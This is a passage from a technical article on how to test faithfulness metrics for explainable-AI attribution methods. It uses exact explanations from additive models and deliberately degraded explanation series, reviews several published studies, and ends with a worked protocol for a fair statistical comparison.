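Each term f_j uses only a small group of features, D_j, and its value at the input is that group's exact contribution. The models tested were 2,000 randomly generated formulas, models that add up smooth curves, and neural networks that add up the outputs of separate smaller networks.

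Explainers use different conventions for their scores, so the scores have to be converted before the comparison. For the flat above, SHAP would ideally return 100, 50 and 140, because it measures contributions against the average. Adding back the average contributions of 500, 100 and −240 gives 600, 150 and −100, the values of the terms in the formula. LIME first rescales each feature by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the area is 20 square metres, LIME's coefficient for area is 200. Dividing that by 20 and multiplying by the flat's area of 60 square metres gives 600. Carmichael and Scheirer criticise earlier tests for comparing SHAP and LIME scores directly with a linear model's coefficients.

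The value of a term is partly a matter of convention. Moving 100 of the constant 200 into the area term would raise the area's contribution from 600 to 700 without changing any prediction. Its contribution compared with the average flat would still be 100, because the shift affects both flats equally. Measuring contributions against a stated baseline therefore defines the true explanation more clearly than reading off the terms.

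Single-feature scores are also hard to check when a term uses several features. Take F = x₁ + x₂x₃ with the values 4, 2 and 3, so that the exact contributions are 4 and 6. An explainer that scores single features gives three numbers, but the formula doesn't determine how to divide the 6 between x₂ and x₃. Carmichael and Scheirer's matching algorithm links each term to every score that shares a feature with it and compares the totals. The scores 4, 3 and 3 match perfectly, but so do 4, −94 and 100. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that large groups can produce perfect but uninformative results, so they also report how well the groups overlap.

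SHAP came closest to the exact contributions. Its cosine distance from them, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for unrelated ones, was at most 0.003 on the six models for tabular data, while LIME's was as high as 0.949. These figures evaluate explainers, but Carmichael and Scheirer also report a result about a metric. They added up each explainer's contributions and measured how well the total predicted the model's output, much as Selbæk and Hammer later did with their curves. The rank correlation between this accuracy and the true quality of the explanations ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across seven models. Each correlation covers only four or five explainers, but the result suggests that an explanation can predict the output well while dividing it wrongly among the features.

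### A correct order and a correct score

Tests with exact explanations detect different faults from tests with a degraded series. The table below blends the flat's exact contributions, measured relative to the average flat, with arbitrary wrong scores of 160, 90 and 40. "Error in total" is the completeness check. "MoRF drop" is the average of the shares of the 290 lost after one removal and after two.

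| Explanation | Area | Rooms | Distance | Error in total | Faithfulness correlation | MoRF drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 50 | 140 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Half wrong | 130 | 70 | 90 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Fully wrong | 160 | 90 | 40 | 0 | −0.36 | 0.43 |

The completeness check gives a perfect score to all three explanations, not only the exact one. The MoRF drop orders the three correctly, but the exact explanation scores only 0.66, the highest score any feature ranking can get for this flat. An evaluator who expected a score of 1 would reject the metric even though its order was correct.

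A developer choosing between two explanations of the same prediction only needs a metric that ranks them correctly. A rule such as "accept explanations above 0.8" also requires the metric to reliably give perfect explanations high scores. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored only the trees' own explanations, so their results do not show whether any of the four metrics would score a damaged version higher.

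### From simple models to deep networks

Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that does badly on additive models should not be expected to do well on ordinary neural networks, which have more and larger interactions between features. The same argument applies to a metric that fails because of its formula, but not to one that fails because of a badly chosen baseline, which the evaluator could change.

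Success on a simple model is weaker evidence, because a metric could do perfectly on the rent model and still fail on the ResNet in the F-Fidelity experiments. Missing pixels made that ResNet far less accurate, whereas an additive formula handles a missing feature exactly as the formula is written. The conflicts between criteria that Shanklin and colleagues describe also cannot appear in a purely additive model.

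Carmichael and Scheirer trained a convolutional network on small images of digits, with each filter covering only two pixels. Although the network is learned from data, its output is still a sum of terms that they can read directly. SHAP's distance from the exact contributions was 0.049 on this network, many times its error on the tabular models.

### Degrading a known explanation

An evaluator can combine the two tests by starting a degraded series from an exact explanation. The evaluator reads the contributions from a transparent model, using the metric's own baseline, and checks that the metric gives them the best possible score. Then the evaluator adds noise in steps and checks the order of the scores. Noise cannot improve on an exact explanation, as it sometimes can on an imperfect reference. A noisier explanation can still have a smaller error than a less noisy one, but the evaluator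 can calculate the true error of each and rank them by that instead of by the amount of noise.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced R-Fidelity, comes close to this design. Its four datasets contain a known motif, a small group of linked nodes that determines the correct label. In MUTAG, for example, the graphs are molecules, and the motif is a chemical group that makes them likely to cause mutations. The experiment removed between 0 and 90% of the motif's links from the explanation and added between 0 and 90% of the other links to it, in six steps each. It then correlated each metric with the number of links by which the damaged explanation differed from the motif. The ideal is −1 for Fid⁺ and 1 for Fid⁻, and GCN and GIN are two designs of graph network:

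| Network, dataset | Fid⁺ | Fid⁺, R-Fidelity | Fid⁻ | Fid⁻, R-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
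| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

R-Fidelity, which here deletes only a tenth of the links in question, recovers the order almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases, while plain Fidelity often fails. An explanation that contains the whole graph trivially gets the best score on both metrics, so the experiment computed each correlation with the share of added links held fixed and then averaged the results. The averaged correlations therefore show whether a metric detects missing links, but not whether it detects wrongly added ones.

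In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, Moustafa describes a similar check from 2025 on artificial tabular data. The check corrupts a known explanation with missing features, extra features and wrong rankings at rates from 0 to 100%, and Moustafa reports that the score under test passed. But that score compares an explanation directly with the known answer, so it should fall almost by definition as errors are added, and nobody can compute it for a model whose explanation is unknown.

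For GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions of Fidelity reverse the order almost exactly. The paper suggests that this network design generalises poorly on that task. If so, the network may not rely on the motif. The motif would then be the wrong reference, because it comes from the data, not the network, and the metrics could even be right. Repeating the series on a graph network with weights set by hand, as Zhang and colleagues set theirs, would remove this doubt about the reference.

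## Design choices that make a comparison of metrics fair

Even when the constructed order is correct, which metric wins can depend on the reference, the type of noise and the settings. Both main experiments have gaps. Zheng and colleagues tried several explainers on pictures but used only six datasets in all. Selbæk and Hammer used 13 datasets but left out the mild damage that would best separate the good metrics.

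### Several references, each checked

In the F-Fidelity experiments on CIFAR-100, R-Fidelity looked perfect with SmoothGrad Squared as the reference but failed with GradCAM, so an evaluator who used only SmoothGrad Squared would have missed the failure. The results for each explainer need separate rows, because plain Fidelity's correlations of −0.68 and 0.81 average close to zero, which hides that both are large and that they have opposite signs.

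A well-known explainer can also fail on one type of model. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, AAAI 2026) measured how well explainers separate relevant from irrelevant pixels on ImageNet. They removed pixels from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, fine-tuned the network's last layer each time, and took the area between the two accuracy curves, which is about 0 for random scores. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on a convolutional network but only 3.3 on a transformer. A variant that adds noise along the path scored about 30 on both.

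One possible reason Integrated Gradients fails is that contributions cancel. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), it raises both features together, so the output stays at 0 along the path and both features score 0, even though changing either one alone would change the output. The F-Fidelity experiments on text transformers used only Integrated Gradients as a reference. Those are different models, so the failure may not carry over, but checking would have taken little work. An evaluator can confirm that the reference beats random scores before adding any noise. This check should use a metric outside the comparison, because a reference chosen using one of the compared metrics would favour that metric.

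The reference explanation also has to explain the output that the metrics measure. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested explainers on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. GradCAM maps made for a single class had an area under the deletion curve of 0.336, against 0.512 for random maps (lower is better). Combining the maps for all three classes into one raised the area to 0.475, most of the way to the random maps' score. If noise were added to the combined map, the map would have little faithfulness to lose.

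### What else the noise changes

Random noise also makes an explanation rougher, and a metric may react to the roughness. Here is an invented heat map for a picture of 16 pixels, with the four highest scores in bold:

| Row | Reference | Noise | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **9**, **8**, 3, 1 | 6, 1, 3, 10 | **7.5**, 4.5, 3, **5.5** |
| 2 | **8**, **7**, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 4, 2 | 4, **7**, 3, 1.5 |
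| 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 5, 8, 1 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 0.5 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 10, 6 | 2.5, 2, **5**, 3 |

A removal metric that treats a quarter of the picture as the explanation deletes four pixels in both cases. The reference's four pixels form a block with four borders between deleted and intact pixels, while the blend's are scattered and have 11. Deleting the blend's top four pixels misses two of the four most important ones, but it also leaves a much more broken-up picture.

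Noise that scatters the removed pixels can raise or lower the score, depending on the metric. A network that wasn't trained on images with missing pixels may fail on scattered holes whatever they cover, which makes noisy explanations look faithful when the most relevant pixels are removed first (MoRF). Retraining can reverse the effect, because a retrained network can infer isolated missing pixels from their neighbours. This would explain why removing a random rectangle did far more harm than removing random pixels in Song and colleagues' experiment.

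The outline of a deleted block can also reveal the class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that, for ImageNet classes with distinctive shapes, such as *sunglasses* and *obelisk*, painting the object black or grey reduced accuracy much less than a masking method that relies less on the mask's shape. Noise breaks up the outline, so deleting the top pixels of a noisy explanation could reduce accuracy more than deleting those of the reference. This might have contributed to the reversed orders with GradCAM on CIFAR-100.

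A control series can show whether a metric responds to something other than faithfulness. The evaluator makes a smooth map from random numbers, without using the model, and degrades it in the same way as the real reference. On average, no level of this series is more faithful than another, so a metric that responds only to faithfulness should not rank the levels consistently.

Noise can also change how much a metric deletes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that removal metrics may penalise explainers unfairly if the explainers' scores are distributed differently, and proposes a correction for the expected loss of information. The same problem can arise within a degraded series. The scores for the film phrase add up to 1.00 in the reference and 1.52 in the 40% blend, so a metric that deletes each word with a probability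 equal to its score deletes that many words on average.

Other kinds of damage avoid some of these side effects:

| Damage | Set of scores | Smoothness of a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Add noise or blend with it | changes | lost |
| Replace some scores with random numbers | changes | lost where replaced |
| Shuffle some of the scores | stays the same | lost where shuffled |
| Shift the whole map sideways, wrapping at the edge | stays the same | mostly kept |

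If a metric detects blending but not shifting, it probably responds to roughness. Shifting also has a drawback, since a small shift of a large region leaves most of the important pixels marked. Using at least two kinds of damage is therefore safer. In Selbæk and Hammer's test, the infidelity metric passed with noise but failed with permuted explanations.

### Spacing the levels

Equal steps in the amount of noise do not produce equal steps in damage. The table shows the expected correlation between a damaged explanation and its reference, for noise with the same spread as the reference:

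| Share of noise, or of scores shuffled | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended with noise | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Shuffled | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

Shuffling gives even steps because the shuffled scores keep their spread but no longer match the right places. To get the same steps by blending in noise, the evaluator would need noise shares of 0, 0.43, 0.57, 0.70, 0.83 and 1.

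If the noise levels are too far apart, all reasonable metrics do well and the test cannot separate them. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison of six metrics, the mildest noise, σ = 0.5, leaves a correlation of 0.89 with the reference. The top three metrics recognised the intact explanation in 93% to 96% of comparisons at that level, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Selbæk and Hammer also tested their own metric at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, which leave correlations of 0.995 and 0.97. Testing all six metrics at those levels would have made the comparison harder.

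Noise levels can also be so close together that every metric orders them correctly only about half the time. Researchers can run a pilot on separate inputs to find a spacing at which a typical metric orders neighbouring levels correctly in, say, 60% to 90% of cases.

The same noise share can damage explanations from two explainers by different amounts. The squaring in SmoothGrad Squared tends to produce a few very large scores and many tiny ones. Noise on the scale of the largest scores would change the ranking of most pixels, while the same noise might barely affect a smooth GradCAM map. Setting each noise level by the degraded explanation's correlation with the reference, preferably a rank correlation, makes the series for different explainers more comparable.

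### Equal settings, tuning and computing

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show how easily an evaluator can choose the winner. They scored three explainers with a deletion curve, using 18 combinations of common settings. The settings were the number of pixels removed at each step, what replaced them, and whether to normalise the scores. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output backwards through the network layer by layer, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from altered inputs. These are the results on a set of small chest X-rays, where lower is better:

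| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency Map | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explainer (standard settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency Map | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each explainer can rank first under some choice of settings, and none of these choices looks unusual. Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking the explainers under every acceptable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. On ImageNet, Saliency Map had the best score under the standard settings and all three manipulated ones, but the worst average rank over all acceptable combinations. The drawbacks are the extra computation and the need to decide which settings are acceptable.

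People who compare metrics can also choose the metrics' settings. Zheng and colleagues left the older metrics at their default values but chose F-Fidelity's settings themselves. In their check on coloured digits, F-Fidelity's settings mattered little, so tuning is less likely to have given it an unfair advantage. Selbæk and Hammer say they tuned none of the five established metrics, but this can also be unfair, because default settings can work well for one metric and badly for another. It would be fairer to give every metric the same number of candidate settings and choose among them on separate data.

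The replacement value alone can determine whether a metric appears to work. In the breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues first replaced patches with a value far below any in the test scans. The areas under the deletion curve ranged from 0.346 to 0.358 for the six explainers, and random maps scored 0.355, so the metric did not distinguish the explainers from random maps. The researchers then used attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore the removed patches. The explainers scored between 0.336 and 0.417, all clearly different from the 0.512 for random maps.

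Metrics can also differ in how much computation they use. Part of the advantage of R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity may come from averaging 50 random deletions per input, while plain Fidelity makes only one. Plain Fidelity could use the same amount of computation by filling the deleted parts with 50 different sets of replacement values.

All metrics should score the same noisy explanations of the same inputs, at the same sparsity levels where these apply. Before looking at the results, the evaluator should convert every score so that a higher score means a more faithful explanation. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to reverse the sign of a metric that did unexpectedly badly.

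### Retraining and fine-tuning

Metrics that train a new network can measure something other than the explanation. Rong and colleagues divide the information available to a retrained network as follows:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here x′ is the altered picture, C is its class, and M is the mask of removed pixels. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The evaluator wants to measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the picture once the mask is known. The second term is the information the mask reveals about the class. The third offsets this leak, and it is 0 if the network can recover the whole mask from the picture.

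*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) prevents the leak by choosing masks that do not depend on the explainer, the image or the class, so I(M; C) = 0, as it is for F-Fidelity's random training masks.

Cai and colleagues identify another problem with ROAR, caused by features with negative scores. Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 100 pictures each, and snow appears in 90 pictures of wolves, 60 of huskies and no others. A network may treat snow as evidence for "wolf" and therefore against "husky". A good explainer gives snow a positive score in the wolf pictures and a negative score in the husky pictures. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores, so the snow disappears from the wolf pictures and stays in the husky pictures. The share of snowy pictures that show huskies rises from 40% to 100%, and the retrained network can use snow to recognise huskies. Its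 accuracy stays high, so ROAR rates the explainer poorly even though the explainer described the original network correctly.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), the extended version of the paper, presents a theorem that shared features of this kind become more informative about the class in which they survive. The proof uses a first-order approximation, so the result can fail when the removal changes many pictures. For example, if a feature appears in 90, 12 and 0 pictures in three classes of 100, deleting it from only the first class reduces its information about the second from 0.087 to 0.066 bits. The leak still exists, because the feature now identifies 12 pictures with certainty as members of the second class.

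Parts of the object itself can also get negative scores. A classifier's last step usually turns its outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. If a feature raises the output for the correct class but raises the outputs for other classes more, the probability of the correct class falls.

When Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the features in three small image datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored worse than random under ROAR. When they instead kept the top-ranked features and retrained on those, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets. They take this as a sign that the new procedure works, because there are theoretical reasons to prefer Integrated Gradients. But a theoretical expectation is weaker evidence than an order known by construction. The procedure also replaces removed features with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which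 may favour that method. Testing the procedure on a degraded series would be a useful next step.

Negative evidence might also help explain ROAR's uneven results in the F-Fidelity experiments. SmoothGrad Squared gives high scores to strong evidence of either sign, and ROAR ordered its noise levels moderately well. GradCAM normally sets negative evidence to zero, so ROAR would leave that evidence in the image. Adding noise would make ROAR delete some of it, and the noisier explanations would then look better. This cannot fully explain the results, since plain Fidelity also reversed the order and involves no retraining.

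F-Fidelity avoids these problems, but its scores are relevant only to the extent that its fine-tuned copy behaves like the original model. Similar accuracy is weak evidence that it does. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet and its copy are each right on about 73% of the pictures, but both could be right on as few as 46%. Zheng and colleagues measure how often the two models give the same answer, but only for this ResNet. Reporting this rate for every dataset would show where the copy is a reasonable substitute.

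Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. Zheng and colleagues compare a few GradCAM maps from the original model and its copy by eye and find them similar. A correlation between the two models' attributions over the whole test set would be stronger evidence.

Random variation in training also affects the two metrics differently. ROAR trains a new network for every noise level, so a poor training run can cause one level to be ranked wrongly. F-Fidelity uses the same copy of the network for all levels, so the effects of a poor run largely cancel out. A fair comparison should therefore average ROAR over several training runs per level, as Cai and colleagues do with five.

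### Datasets, intervals and multiple comparisons

Selbæk and Hammer have results for 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, but average them for each dataset and test the 13 averages. The results for one dataset are not independent, because its splits share most of their rows and the four models learn from the same data. If all 80 results for a dataset were practically identical, counting them separately would make the standard error about nine times too small.

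They do not follow this rule everywhere. They report a p-value of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the correlation of 0.12 between their metric and infidelity. That p-value treats 4,160 explanations as independent, so it provides little evidence about whether the correlation would hold on new datasets.

Counting by dataset also weakens the evidence for F-Fidelity. By macro correlation, it beat plain Fidelity on five of the six datasets and tied on BoolQ. A sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give such a one-sided result, gives p = 0.06. F-Fidelity beat R-Fidelity on two datasets and tied on four, which gives p = 0.5. It may well be better than both, but six datasets are too few to establish that.

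Intervals help show which changes in a ranking matter. Poolpol and colleagues stress that rankings depend on the replacement value, and their two best explainers swapped places when it changed. GradCAM scored 0.347 and Gradient Attention Rollout 0.346 with black patches, but they scored 0.323 and 0.327 with each scan's minimum intensity. The 95% intervals overlap almost completely, so the swap could be due to chance.

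Poolpol and colleagues compute an interval for each of the three classes and average the limits, which makes the result about 1.7 times too wide if the classes have similar standard errors. Because both explainers scored the same scans, an interval for the difference between them would be more informative than two separate ones. The same applies to two metrics that score the same degraded series.

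Repeating the noise draws reduces another source of random variation. If a metric's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across draws, the average of five draws has a standard error of about 2.2 points. More draws do not make up for having few datasets, because they do not reduce the differences between datasets.

When a new metric is compared with several others, one comparison may look significant by chance. The Holm correction, which Selbæk and Hammer use to compare explainers, reduces this risk. With three comparisons, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, stopping at the first result of 0.05 or more. For p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the first becomes 0.03 and is significant. The second becomes 0.06, so neither it nor the third is significant.

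### Who designs the test

Researchers who propose a metric often design the test used to show that it works. Zheng and colleagues chose the references, noise levels and competing metrics for the test of their own metric, F-Fidelity, and Selbæk and Hammer also designed the test of theirs. Even honest researchers tend to look harder for mistakes when their own method does worse than the others.

Publishing the degraded explanations would let others score them with new metrics. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest an open database of standardised evaluation results, which could serve a similar purpose. Each metric's supporters could also choose its settings, while someone with no stake in the result chooses the datasets.

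### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to compare a new metric with three established ones. The numbers below are a reasonable starting point, not a standard:

1. Write down the definition of faithfulness, the direction of each metric and the rule for naming a winner before computing any scores.
2. Choose 12 datasets covering at least three types of data, and train two different models on each.
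3. Explain every model with four explainers that work in different ways. Replace any explainer that does not beat random scores on a metric outside the comparison.
4. Make six levels with correlations of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 with the reference, once by blending and once by shuffling. Use five random draws for each damaged level. If a pilot shows that the test is too easy or too hard, adjust the spacing before starting.
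5. Make a control series for each model in the same way, starting from random scores that are as smooth as the real explanations.
6. Let each metric choose among ten candidate settings on two additional datasets, and allow 50 model runs per explanation.
7. Score 200 test inputs per dataset. For each input, record the share of the 15 pairs of levels that the metric orders correctly, counting ties as half. Average the results into one accuracy per dataset.

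The new metric counts as better than a competitor only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its average lead over the 12 datasets is at least 3 percentage points.
- A paired test over the datasets gives p < 0.05 after the Holm correction.
- It leads with at least three of the four explainers and with both kinds of damage.
- Its accuracy on the control series is between 45% and 55%.

If it misses any of them, the test has not shown that it is better.

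With four explainers and one control, each of the 24 models needs five references. Each reference has one undamaged version and 50 damaged ones, which makes 6,120 sets of explanations. Scoring 200 inputs per set with 50 model runs each takes about 61 million runs, which is practical for small models. ROAR would require training 6,120 networks. At the speed that Zheng and colleagues report for Tiny-ImageNet, training alone would take about 200 days. Cai and colleagues report that the version that fine-tunes only the last layer is about 100 times faster, so it would take about two days. ROAR also gives no scores for single inputs, so comparisons with it must use the average for each level.

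To illustrate the rule with invented results, suppose the new metric leads one competitor on the 12 datasets by 6, 4, 8, 1, 5, 3, −2, 7, 4, 2, 6 and 4 percentage points. The average lead is 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.8. A paired t-test gives p = 0.0004, or at most 0.0012 after correction for three comparisons. The leads for the four explainers are 9, 5, 4 and −2 points, and the metric leads with both blending and shuffling. It wins if its accuracy on the control series is 51%, but at 70% the lead does not count, because the metric is partly detecting the roughness that the damage adds.
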